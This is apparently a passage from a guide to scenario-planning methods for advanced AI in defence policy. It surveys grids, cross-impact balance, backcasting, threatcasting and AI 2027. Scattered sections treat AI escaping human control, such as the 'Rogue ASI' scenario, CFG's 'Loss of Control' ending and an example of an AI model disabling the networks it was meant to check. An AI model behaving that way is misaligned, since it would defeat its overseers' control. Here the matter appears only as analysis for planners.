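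People who use the matrix also disagree about what it is. In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) found that even planners of the same school interpret it in two ways, as a grid or as frames. On a grid, the axes are scales, and the ministry could mark where the world is today and track its movement from year to year. That requires measurable end points and reasonably independent axes. As frames, the corners are four contrasting ways of looking at the same situation. The contrast matters more than the measurements, and positions between the corners mean little. RAND's outcomes make sense only as frames, because a halt in development is not further along any scale than a Chinese victory.

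The main argument for the matrix is that it takes little time and few staff. According to Derbyshire and colleagues, consultants at Global Business Network developed it in the 1980s, when managers were short of time and companies were cutting their strategy departments. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* recommends it as quick, flexible and useful for checking whether a policy holds up in a range of conditions. A defence ministry with two days and fifteen people can finish a matrix but might never finish a more thorough exercise.

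The matrix is also easy to criticise, which is an advantage in government. A minister can see the two axes at a glance and ask why nobody considered AI companies. Scenarios are much harder to question when an experienced planner has picked four by judgement, as Wack's team did after it gave up on the two-by-two matrix, or when software has picked them from thousands.

The worst effect of the matrix may be that it discourages analysts from trying other methods. Researchers have counted at least 23 distinct approaches to scenario planning, and an analyst who knows only this one will look for two axes whether or not the problem has them. Ten uncertainties with two outcomes each can combine in 1,024 ways, and a matrix covers four of them. No minister will read even 50 scenarios, so any method has to leave out nearly all the combinations. With a matrix, the analyst makes most of that choice by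 picking the axes, often on the first morning.

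## Working with more than two uncertainties

Each additional uncertainty with two outcomes doubles the number of possible combinations. Three uncertainties give 8 combinations, nine give 512, and *n* give 2 to the power *n*. If some have more than two outcomes, the analyst multiplies the numbers of outcomes together, so uncertainties with five, two and three outcomes give 30 combinations.

Analysts who want to use more than two uncertainties therefore have to limit the number of combinations. They can stop at three uncertainties and write up every combination, use their judgement to pick a few combinations from a larger grid, or remove the combinations that contradict themselves. Three recent studies of advanced AI each used a different one of these methods, and they describe quite different ways that things could go wrong.

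### Keeping every combination

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), a Foreign Affairs article, keeps all eight combinations of answers to three questions. The questions are whether AI will reach superintelligence (AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself) or hit limits that last a long while, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Sullivan is the former national security adviser who defended Global Trends, and Tal Feldman is a law student who has built AI systems for the US government.

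| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence, hard to copy** | 1. Something between an arms race and a space race | 2. America alone at the top |
| **Superintelligence, easy to copy** | 3. Superintelligence spreads to almost everyone | 4. A brief American lead |
| **Limited AI, hard to copy** | 5. A long, grinding race to innovate | 6. A comfortable American lead |
| **Limited AI, easy to copy** | 7. A race to spread AI systems abroad | 8. A contest over deployment, as with 5G |

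Once all eight worlds are described, an official can compare how one policy would work in each. In World One, Washington would tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them. In World Three, chip controls would be useless if China had its own alternative, but would still buy time if China was stealing or imitating American models. In World Seven, they might hurt America's efforts to sell its AI abroad. Two officials may therefore disagree about export controls because they disagree about how easy AI is to copy, and Sullivan and Feldman hope the grid will expose such differences.

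Some of the worlds are unlikely to last. If America reached superintelligence in World Two, China would probably start racing immediately, turning World Two into World One. A plan for World Two therefore covers a short period of unknown length. According to the article, Beijing's choice depends partly on the answers to the other two questions, so the axes are not independent.

Filling every cell also doesn't make the set of scenarios complete. The eight worlds cover every combination of answers to the three questions, but two people chose those questions, and all three bear on America's lead over China. The European ministry with the borrowed American model appears only as an ally that Washington might supply, and whether Washington would do so isn't one of the questions.

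### Five scenarios out of thirty

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the results in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

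The organisers used three variables. AI capabilities could follow five paths to 2030, from a stall to superintelligence. People might or might not be able to control AI reliably. The frontier could have many developers, two close rivals or a single leader. From the 30 combinations, the organisers took five scenarios:

- **AI Stall:** AI barely improves, but becomes more reliable and spreads widely.
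- **Precarious Precipice:** AI is very capable and mostly controllable, and may be one breakthrough away from AGI.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more actors each control a superintelligence.
- **Hyperpower:** one actor controls the only superintelligence.
- **Rogue ASI:** nobody can control the superintelligence that somebody has built.

They also published their reasons for the selection. The last column below is a judgement about the cost of each choice.

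| Choice | Reason given | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Favour extreme futures | They are harder to handle, and governments neglect them | Most moderate futures |
| Merge a plateau with continued fast progress | Nobody could be sure that a plateau would last | A plateau long enough to plan around |
| Skip AGI and go straight to superintelligence | AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence | The time in between |
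| Below AGI, use only controllable AI | Weaker AI is easier to control, and people adopt reliable AI faster | Unreliable AI that people adopt anyway |
| Keep controllable superintelligence, though "highly unlikely" | Companies and governments are aiming for it | Nothing, but it takes up two of the five places |

Skipping AGI is the most doubtful of these choices. Even if AGI leads to superintelligence within a year, governments would have to make many of their decisions during that year. For example, Washington might cut off foreign customers, and a ministry that had tested its plans only against the worlds before AGI and after superintelligence would have no plan for it.

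Variables that the organisers had left out also split some of the chosen scenarios into versions. They had set aside whether companies or governments control AI, but the answer matters so much that Hypercompetition has two versions and Hyperpower has six. Counting each version separately brings the total from five scenarios to eleven.

The organisers did this pruning beforehand, as at the Dutch workshop the same spring, and sent participants the uncertainties and scenarios in a background paper.

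### Striking out contradictions

Morphological analysis is a more systematic way to prune. The analyst lists the possible outcomes of each uncertainty, compares outcomes of different uncertainties in pairs, and strikes out pairs that cannot occur together. This eliminates every future that contains one of those pairs. With nine two-way uncertainties, the analyst checks 144 pairs instead of 512 futures.

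Suppose the European ministry has four uncertainties: whether AI progress is slow or fast, whether American laboratories are independent or state-run, whether American companies publish their best models or keep them closed, and whether Washington allows or bans foreign use of those models. The possible combinations make 16 futures.

| Pair struck out | Why | Futures left |
|---|---|---|
| Washington bans foreign use, and companies publish their best models | Anyone abroad could download them | 12 |
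| Laboratories are state-run, and publish their best models | A government that had seized them would want secrecy | 10 |
| Progress is slow, and laboratories are state-run | Nobody would bother to seize a stalled industry | 8 |

Only the first pair is a contradiction. Ruling out the other two relies on opinions about how governments behave, and the opinion behind the third is weak. A frightened government might seize the laboratories because it expects rapid progress that then doesn't happen. The ministry would lose its supplier and gain nothing, but its analysts have excluded that scenario.

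The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, used this method on a much larger scale. It started with 25 uncertainties and narrowed them to nine, chosen to be as independent of one another as possible. It dropped some, such as a public backlash, as "upstream" because they matter mainly through their effects on the rest, and others, such as job losses, as "downstream" because they follow from the rest. All nine were yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.

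CFG then published four rules for removing combinations, with reasons. Some of the rules are odd:

- One removes futures with a clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China and no treaty. This makes sense if the front-runner is American. But a Chinese developer could be a year ahead of everyone, and the leading American one would then certainly be less than a year ahead of China.
- Another is meant to drop futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The printed settings pair such models with failed guardrails, which are the futures CFG wanted to keep.
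- A third removes any future in which AI research has not been automated and nobody has found a dependable way to align very capable AI with its developers' goals. Taken literally, that removes the world as it was in 2025.
- The last assumes that America and China would not start an AI arms race unless AI had automated AI research. Governments often race because of what they expect, so this is as questionable as the ministry's third rule.

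Outsiders can find these problems only because CFG published its rules, which few teams do. The rules, applied exactly, still leave 210 of the 512 combinations. CFG's staff narrowed these to about ten storylines by discussing which futures differed enough to matter to policymakers. They described that step only in general terms, with one example.

About 20 experts from academia, civil society and government then commented on the drafts, but CFG did not ask them to choose among the 210 combinations. It excluded anyone with direct ties to industry, to avoid commercial influence. CFG had assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict, and the experts' comments led it to add an ending in which the rivalry continues.

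CFG's *The future of AI* uses nine uncertainties to build five scenarios, each with two endings. It introduces them through just two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several dominate, so a busy reader still sees the scenarios in terms of only two uncertainties.

### Where loss of control appears

| | Sullivan and Feldman | Cass-Beggs and da Mota | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
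| Possible combinations | 8 | 30 | 512 |
| Published set | 8 worlds | 5 scenarios, two of them with several versions | 5 scenarios with 10 endings |
| Loss of control | A risk inside some worlds | One of three variables | Alignment is one of nine variables, and one ending is called "Loss of Control" |
| China | Its strategy is an axis | One of the possible leaders | Two of nine variables: America's lead and the arms race |
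| Who chose the survivors | Nobody, since all eight stayed | The organisers | The staff, with later expert comments |
| Reasons for the selection | None needed, but little on why these three axes | Published | Published for four rules, vague for the grouping |

Making loss of control a variable can change how a policy is judged. Suppose an American official proposes a crash programme to reach superintelligence before China. In World One, Sullivan and Feldman say that Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project while also working with Beijing to reduce the risk of losing control. The official could conclude that the programme is sound but needs some diplomacy alongside it. In the Rogue ASI scenario, the country that finishes first has built something that may disempower everyone, including its makers, and the recommended response is to stop anyone from building it.

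Sullivan and Feldman suggest that a later version of their grid could separate beneficial from dangerous superintelligence, once superintelligence is clearly within reach. That seems late, because by then Washington might have spent years and a great deal of money on plans that were never tested against this distinction. The new axis would also add only four worlds, since it would not apply to the four with limited AI.

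None of the Canadian set's variables covers what Beijing wants. Readers learn that two superpowers might each control a superintelligence, but they can't use the set to compare a China racing to develop advanced AI with one that would rather copy it. Like the government trend lists, the Canadian and CFG sets are less independent than they look, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota were among CFG's experts.

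### Adding up weak influences

Ruling out pairs of outcomes works only when the two clearly conflict. Most influences are weaker, but several together can make a future implausible even when no single pair is impossible. Cross-impact balance accounts for this by scoring each influence and adding up the scores.

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) describes a version in which experts rate how strongly each outcome of one factor hinders or supports each outcome of the others, from –3 to +3. A future is consistent if each factor's outcome has at least as much support from the other factors' outcomes as any alternative would.

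Here is a small invented example with three factors. A minus sign means a push towards the opposite outcome.

| If this is the case | Push towards fast progress | Push towards tense US–China relations | Push towards Washington sharing with allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast | – | +2 | –1 |
| Progress is slow | – | –2 | +1 |
| Relations are tense | +2 | – | +2 |
| Relations are calm | –1 | – | 0 |
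| Washington shares | 0 | +1 | – |
| Washington withholds | 0 | 0 | – |

In the future the ministry fears most, progress is fast, relations are tense and Washington withholds its best models. Fast progress counts against sharing by 1, but tense relations count for it by 2. The total is +1 for sharing, so this future is inconsistent.

Only two of the eight possible futures pass. In one, progress is slow, relations are calm and Washington shares. In the other, progress is fast, relations are tense and Washington still shares. The ministry's first two-axis matrix did not include this second future.

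The ministry should not rule out the feared future yet, because this result depends on one number. The experts gave tense relations a +2 because they thought a worried Washington would pull its allies closer. If they change that to 0, the feared future becomes consistent and the one with fast progress and sharing is no longer consistent. The ministry can now ask its specialists on American politics whether tense relations would have the effect the experts assumed.

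Filtering scenarios for consistency favours settled futures, in which all the outcomes support one another, but a defence ministry often has to act while things are unsettled. Ross and Ross acknowledge that their method does not model sudden breaks from one system to another, and that a consistent set of outcomes may still not make a coherent story. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, add that both cross-impact balance and morphological analysis produce an end state without the events that lead to it.

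### Letting software find the scenarios

Analysts who have a computer model of a problem can reverse the usual order by testing a policy before they write the scenario. They run the model thousands of times with different inputs, mark the runs in which the policy fails, and look for the conditions those runs share. Those conditions become the scenario. This technique, called scenario discovery, grew out of defence research. Lempert and Bonomo (1998), in *New Methods for Robust Science and Technology Planning*, tested an early version of the many-runs approach at RAND for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

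The most common algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with a box that contains every run. It tries cutting a thin slice off each side, keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs, and repeats this until the box holds too few runs to be useful. Analysts judge the box by its density, the share of its runs that fail, and its coverage, the share of all failures it contains. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), an alternative that builds decision trees often scores better on both measures, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

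Sytsma's simulations of an AGI lead illustrate such a box, although Sytsma did not use PRIM. Suppose a run counts as a failure if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's. A box defined by the single condition that better AI speeds up its own improvement then contains 96 per cent of the failures (its coverage), and about 78 per cent of the runs in the box are failures (its density). Nobody had to choose an axis in advance to identify this condition.

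However, the scenario can only involve things that are in the model. Sytsma's model leaves out loss of control, so no algorithm could find a scenario involving it. Running thousands of futures also takes a lot of work, and *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists this as a criticism of robust decision-making, a related method.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried another kind of software, which generates sequences of events. They gave it six countries (China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States) and rules about what governments do, such as massing forces before an attack. Each of the 15 pairs of countries could be at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 combinations. The program started from news and other records of the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowed at most five events per sequence. It found eight reachable outcomes with at least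 one war.

Five of the 15 pairs of countries fought in at least one of the eight scenarios. Three of those five had gone to war by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The ten pairs that the program kept at peace in every scenario also stayed at peace in reality. A random choice of five pairs would include all three that went to war only about once in 45 tries.

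This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the rules after the wars had happened, and they present it as an illustration, not a test. Some of the paths are also strange. In the one that ends with Russia invading Ukraine, Ukraine first asks Iran for help against Russia, whereas in reality Iran supplied Russia with drones.

The limit of five events per story also excluded some possibilities in a way that was easy to miss. In June 2025 all three wars were going on at once, but no story was long enough to include them all. Similarly, for shipping through the Suez Canal, the program found the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024, because reaching them took more than five events.

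### Language models in place of experts

For 15 factors with three possible outcomes each, cross-impact balance requires experts to agree on 1,890 scores, which would take over 30 hours at one minute per score. Ross and Ross used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to produce the scores in a trial about Germany's energy transition up to 2050.

The model played five experts, in areas such as policy, technology and public attitudes, with instructions to argue, record disagreements and then reach one answer on every item. It chose the 15 factors, scored their influences on one another, and gave each score a confidence level from 1 to 5. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations, varying the scores more where confidence was low. Finally, the model played ten stakeholders, who picked from a shortlist of four the path in which Germany comes close to net-zero emissions with little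 use of hydrogen.

The trial shows that a language model can complete the whole procedure and leave a record that anyone can check, in this case more than 250,000 words of argument. Human workshops rarely leave a comparable record. Repeating the procedure with a model is also cheap, which matters for AI because scores can be out of date within months.

When one language model plays five experts, all five have learned from the same data, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that the scores are good than agreement among five people would be. Their disagreements may partly reflect the instructions, which called for them. Abdelwahed and colleagues also report that stories written by language models read smoothly but are often inconsistent, and contradictions are easier to miss in a smooth story.

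The ministry could sensibly have a language model fill in a first table of scores, then change the scores one at a time to see which of them alter the surviving futures. In the small example above, changing the score for how tense relations affect Washington's willingness to share altered them. The ministry's experts could spend their afternoon on scores like that one.

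## Writing the path: backward from an end state or forward from today

An analyst who has picked scenarios from a grid, or with software, has a set of end states but still needs a story that leads to each one. A ministry can't do much with "two states hold comparable AGI in 2032" until somebody has worked out what happens from 2027 onward. The analyst can work backward from the end state, asking at each step what must have come before (backcasting), or work forward from today, asking what happens next (forward extrapolation).

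### Backcasting

After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the energy analyst Amory Lovins and others described societies that used energy very differently, and worked out what would have to change to reach them. John Robinson, a Canadian environmental researcher, named this method "backcasting" in 1982. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed it for changes 20 to 100 years ahead. The analyst takes a future that people want, works back from it to the present, and asks whether it is physically possible and which policies it would require, rather than how likely it is.

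Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, describe four steps that most backcasting studies share:

1. Define the problem, its scale and the people it affects.
2. Describe one or more desirable futures.
3. Work out the path between each future and the present, with milestones along the way.
4. Identify the decisions that would start the world down that path.

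In energy policy, analysts can check the third step with arithmetic, as Hooker explains in *Towards a Philosophy and Practice of Energy Policy Making*. The analyst starts with the services a society wants, such as warm homes, and chooses technologies to provide them. The analyst then calculates how much fuel those technologies need and how much coal, oil or sunlight it takes to produce that fuel, and adds the energy needed to build all the equipment. If the total is more than the country can produce or buy, the analyst has to change the design.

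An AI analyst can make similar calculations for chips and electricity, but most AI scenarios also depend on how frightened a government will be in 2028, which nobody can calculate.

Wilson and colleagues admit that some teams plan forward from the present with the ending in mind, rather than working backward from it. Researchers have also written much more about the first three steps than about the fourth, so backcasting often has little connection to the decisions a government faces now.

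*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) describes a RAND workshop on AI in June 2024, where 12 people, including two former members of Congress, imagined themselves in 2045. The organisers gave them two pleasant futures, one with direct democracy at every level of society and one in which AI-augmented and ordinary humans lived in harmony. Participants had to explain which actions between 2025 and 2030 had made their future possible, what followed, and which surprises had helped or got in the way. The organisers also presented three historical cases, including the spread of electricity, to keep the stories realistic.

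The participants' suggestions included more flexible regulation and more international cooperation. They could probably have suggested both without imagining 2045. Lempert and colleagues concluded that next time participants should write their own futures, backed by more data. The organisers had also chosen to leave out existential risks from AGI. This made the day more cheerful, but any path to 2045 has to pass through the years in which those risks could arise.

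### Threatcasting

Researchers at Arizona State University and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point use a military version called threatcasting, which usually starts from a future that people fear. Vanatta and Johnson (2018), in *Threatcasting*, set out the procedure, which comes down to this:

1. **Fix an end state.** Participants hear short talks by experts and list the main points. Groups of three or four then roll a 20-sided die to pick the points their future must include, and write a story about one person facing a threat ten years from now.
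2. **List what must precede it.** The group switches to the adversary's side and asks which barriers the adversary had to overcome, and what technology, training and partners it needed.
3. **Place decision points.** These are "gates", meaning actions that defenders could take to prevent the threat, reduce the harm or recover from it.
4. **Derive signposts.** These are "flags", meaning events that defenders do not control and that would push the world towards the threat in a way that is hard to reverse.

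The die stops people from choosing only the points that fit a future they already had in mind. The ten-year horizon takes them past their current projects and bosses, so they have less to defend. In the 2017 exercise, four researchers then studied the results separately for 30 days before comparing notes, so that no dominant personality could steer the findings.

The groups also put their gates and flags on a timeline. The ASU Threatcasting Lab's *A Widening Attack Plain* (2019) sets milestones for the next four and eight years. It also separates actions the Army can take alone from those that require working with others or influencing them.

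In one group's story from the 2017 exercise, Gill, a technology billionaire, has a team of Americans building AI to manage city power grids. A friend persuades Gill to move the team to a university in a wealthy Middle Eastern country. In 2027 Gill discovers that the host government is using the AI to direct a robot army, which attacks a neighbour's electricity supply. The government's main barrier had been its lack of expertise in AI and robotics, so it wanted the team.

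The group suggested three gates: governments should identify civilian AI research that could become a weapon, countries should protect their infrastructure, and AI research should become an open, collective effort. But open research would have given the host government much of the expertise it lacked. A backcast produces a list of possible actions, and someone then has to run the story forward with each one added to see whether it helps.

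The flags were weak too. One was that market forces would encourage AI development, but that was already happening in 2017, so it could not serve as an early sign of this particular future.

### Forward extrapolation and "AI 2027"

To write forward, an analyst takes a trend, names the mechanism that drives it, and asks how each actor would respond. Where more than one response is plausible, the analyst writes a branch.

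The best-known AI example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI and then founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The team had no particular ending in mind. They wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each following period in turn until the story ended, and then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

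AI 2027 starts from the growth in computing power. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, and in late 2025 a fictional company, OpenBrain, is building data centres that could train a model with 10²⁸. AI then speeds up progress by helping with AI research. By early 2026 OpenBrain is improving its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it could without AI. Algorithms account for about half of all progress in the scenario and extra computing power for the rest, so overall progress is about 25 per cent faster.

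Next, Beijing sees its companies falling behind, starts to merge their research, and plans to steal OpenBrain's model. It can probably steal a model only once, so it has to decide whether to take the current one or wait for a better one. The story later splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The team wrote the slowdown ending second because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same start.

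By the usual defence definition, "AI 2027" is a forecast as much as a scenario, since its authors aimed for predictive accuracy. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the date partly because changing it would have been annoying, and suggested reading the story as a fast case, at around the 80th percentile. Many people still took the title literally. In January 2026 the team complained in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles about its changing dates contained substantial errors.

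The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

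Their simplest calculation shows why a forward chain is easy to argue with: a critic who doubts one number can change it and see how the date moves. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers at the leading companies work twice as fast, and that the companies could do without them once AI made the work 20 times faster. The gain, which is the speed-up minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. If it doubles every five months, that takes about 21 months, which gives spring 2028. But Kokotajlo also thought the current speed-up could be as low as 1.04 times, which would move the date to spring 2030.

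Lifland and colleagues also graded the original story. They found that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well. The story put the leading Chinese company about six months behind OpenBrain, and the real gap was about four months on one index of AI capabilities. However, "China Wakes Up" had not come true. As far as they could tell, Beijing had not merged its AI projects or made a crash effort to acquire computing power.

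The technical steps were therefore more accurate than the political one, much as Wise found that Americans predicted technologies better than their effects. A percentage can describe a trend that runs at 75 per cent of the expected speed, but it can't describe the political miss, because Beijing either decided to nationalise its AI research or didn't.

Since August, the team has forecast only what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts clearer, but a defence ministry mostly wants to know what happens when a government intervenes, and it now has to forecast that itself.

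### One end state, two chains

Suppose an analyst wants a path to a world in which America and China have comparable AGI at the end of 2032. "Comparable" means that both systems can do the same tasks, and that China has the chips to run at least half as many copies as America can. The steps below are invented, but some of the starting figures are real.

Working backward:

1. By the start of 2032, a Chinese developer has trained an AGI, and China has at least half as much computing power for AI as America.
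2. By mid-2030, Chinese factories are making advanced chips in huge numbers, because it takes more than a year to make enough and install them.
3. By 2029, China has its own machines for printing those chips, because export controls keep ASML's best machines out of the country.
4. By the end of 2027, builders have started on the factories. Sytsma's range for a chip factory was 2.5 to 6.5 years, so only the fastest case fits.
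5. By autumn 2027, something has convinced Beijing that AGI is close enough to justify the cost.

Working forward:

1. In December 2026, the best Chinese downloadable model is about three months behind the best public American one. China has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, a figure from "AI 2027" that Lifland and colleagues still found reasonable in August.
2. In 2027, AI does more of the research at American laboratories. Experiments need chips, and America has more of them, so the gap grows to six months.
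3. In 2028, American laboratories keep their best models to themselves for longer. Some Chinese developers extract capabilities from American models, a practice described in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), and they now have less to copy. The gap grows to a year.
4. In early 2029, Beijing decides that it is losing and starts building factories. The first can't open before mid-2031.
5. In 2031, an American company reaches AGI. At the end of 2032, China is just reaching it too, but can run only a small fraction as many copies.

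The backward and forward chains do not match in two places. Beijing has to commit itself by autumn 2027 in the backward chain, but does so more than a year later in the forward one. The printing machines are a harder problem, because nothing in the forward chain produces them. They appear in the backward chain in 2029 only because the ending requires them. A reader could easily miss this unexplained step, which is the main danger of a fixed end state. Pavel and colleagues took the same risk when they put outcomes on one axis and found a route to each.

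The forward chain has the opposite fault. In it, Beijing waits until 2029 mostly because it isn't rushing now, and American companies stay ahead mostly because they are ahead now. An analyst who wrote only this chain would probably conclude that comparable AGI in 2032 was not worth planning for. Writing the backward chain at least makes the analyst ask what could bring it about.

| What might close the gap | Does it solve the chip shortage? | What the European ministry would face |
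|---|---|---|
| Washington sells China its best chips | Yes, without new factories | Two strong suppliers, both looking for customers |
| Chinese researchers find a method that needs far fewer chips | Yes | Perhaps a free model it can run itself, and an angry ally |
| Chinese spies steal an American AGI | No, since China could run few copies | A sudden end to its American contract |
| The two governments agree to limit AI together | Yes, by holding America back | Models that foreign inspectors have approved |

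Theft, a common turn in stories about AI, leads to this end state only if something else supplies the chips. The events in the first row have partly begun, since CNAS reports that President Trump has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, though these are not America's best.

The last row resembles the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), in which Washington and Beijing delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the deal, as Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. The team estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The writers had America choose wisely at every turn, but required China to follow its own interests.

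While writing it, the team found a gap like the one above, as the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes. They wanted the two countries to agree to a pause, but realised that neither could check whether the other was complying, because much of the verification technology did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. So the team that wrote "AI 2027" strictly forward had to work backward once they wanted a particular outcome.

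### Starting from AGI

In "Superpowers and AGI", a CNAS paper published in August 2026, Jacob Stokes skips the path to AGI. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how it would affect the rivalry between America and China.

Stokes considers five mechanisms. AGI could raise economic growth and output, give a state more influence over what people around the world read and believe, create new military capabilities, escape control on a large scale, or upset politics through its wider effects. Stokes also looks for limits on each one. For example, a system that can do a valuable task may still cost more than other ways of doing it.

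The study then takes the two governments through four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. Their choices change from phase to phase. When China is about to get AGI, Washington has to decide whether to try to stop China, and Stokes recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might do so. If China gets AGI first, Washington would want to copy or steal the technology, and Stokes recommends preparing for that too.

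This is forward reasoning from an assumed starting point. In a backcast, AGI would be the end state, and the analyst would have to explain how the world reached it. The worked example above ends where Stokes's fourth phase begins, so Stokes can examine what two governments with AGI would do to each other without explaining where China got its chips.

Starting from an end state lets people who disagree about when AGI will arrive, or whether it will, still discuss its consequences. But the path to that state affects what comes after it. If America and China reached parity through a treaty, each would have inspectors in the other's data centres, whereas parity reached through theft and smuggling might leave them close to war. Both worlds belong to the fourth phase, but a ministry would need quite different plans for each.

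Stokes fills in part of the path by examining whether China is pursuing AGI at all. Stokes finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but that China's AI developers don't orient their work around it the way Silicon Valley's do. This makes Beijing's slowness in the forward chain more believable and the autumn 2027 deadline in the backward chain harder to meet.

### Investments and contingency plans

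Vanatta and Johnson favour working backward for decisions about money and organisation. Participants finish with a dated list of investments and reforms, which suits armed forces that must budget for several possible futures at once. Working backward also gives the latest date each item can start, which the forward chain above doesn't provide because nothing in it has to be ready by a particular year.

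Wilson and colleagues are more doubtful about backcasting. They describe it as a tool for broad problems over 30 years or more, and note that organisations usually allocate capital with decision analysis, which compares clear options over less than five years. They would combine the two, using backcasting to find the path and decision analysis to choose the first steps. This seems right for AI, because a backcast can show that work on a factory must start by 2027, but not whether the money would be better spent elsewhere.

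The AI Futures Project argues that scenarios for contingency planning should be written forward from today. It compares an AI policy to an invasion plan, which should account for the enemy's likely reactions. The writer keeps asking what happens next, and whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. A ministry with thirty days to replace its AI supplier, for example, needs to know who else has lost access, what they will try to buy, and how Washington will react to an offer. Writing forward helps answer these questions because each step builds on the consequences of the last. The project also warns that people may grow too attached to a story they have written in detail, so a contingency plan should work in several scenarios.

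Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that America should make its AI industry more resilient, which would help whatever course AGI takes. The European ministry's forty specialists are a smaller investment of this kind, and the ministry can time it by reasoning both forward and backward. In the forward chain, American laboratories start holding back their best models in 2028. If specialists take three years to train, the ministry should have started recruiting in 2025 to have them ready by then.

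## Checking assumptions and setting signposts: intelligence techniques

A scenario depends on many assumptions that its writers took for granted. Intelligence agencies have written procedures, which they call structured analytic techniques, for making such assumptions explicit and monitoring whether they hold.

### Why the agencies adopted them

Richards Heuer and Jack Davis, two CIA veterans, promoted many of the techniques as optional aids. That changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Inquiries into the attacks dealt mainly with how the CIA and the FBI worked together, but RAND researchers thought analysis had also been central to the failures. On Iraq, analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein had kept the weapons, so they tended to read a lack of evidence as a sign that he had hidden them well.

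In 2004 Congress required US intelligence agencies to carry out "alternative analysis", and a 2007 directive told analysts to use structured techniques routinely. Britain and other allies made similar reforms. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the agencies adopted most of the techniques because they looked sensible, but made little effort to test them.

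### Five techniques

The standard American guide is the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*. The British defence ministry has its own, including the *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021).

In a **key assumptions check**, analysts write down their main judgement and list everything that must be true for it to hold, whether stated or not. They ask why they believe each assumption, whether it was once true but no longer is, and what would follow if it were false. Then they keep only the assumptions that the judgement depends on. In the Washington sniper case of 2002, a check might have led police to question their assumption that the killer was a white man acting alone in a white van. The killers were two black men in a blue car.

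PHIA, the office that sets British standards for intelligence assessment, similarly asks that every report separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions.

**High-impact/low-probability analysis** starts from an event that most colleagues think unlikely, such as an AI model disabling the networks it was deployed to check. The analyst explains why the event would matter, works out one or more ways it could happen, and lists early signs of each.

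In a **"What If?" analysis**, the analyst assumes that an event has already happened and explains how it came about. This keeps participants from spending the whole meeting on whether it could happen. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) describes an exercise of this kind by several American agencies. Participants examined what might trigger a damaging event, when it might happen and who might be responsible, without estimating its likelihood. The exercise produced a strong warning, but a reader would still not know how much to spend in response.

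The **cone of plausibility** starts from the most ordinary future. The European ministry with the borrowed American model might assume that Washington keeps sharing it, prices rise slowly and the backup model stays useful. It would write a baseline for 2035 from those assumptions, then change one or two of them to get alternatives and make one drastic change to get a wild card. A cone always includes a future close to the present, which the Dutch set dropped. But if the baseline is badly wrong, the alternatives built around it may be wrong in the same way.

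Analysts write an **indicators list** of what they would expect to see if each scenario were coming true, and review it regularly. An indicator serves the same purpose as a signpost.

### One sentence taken apart

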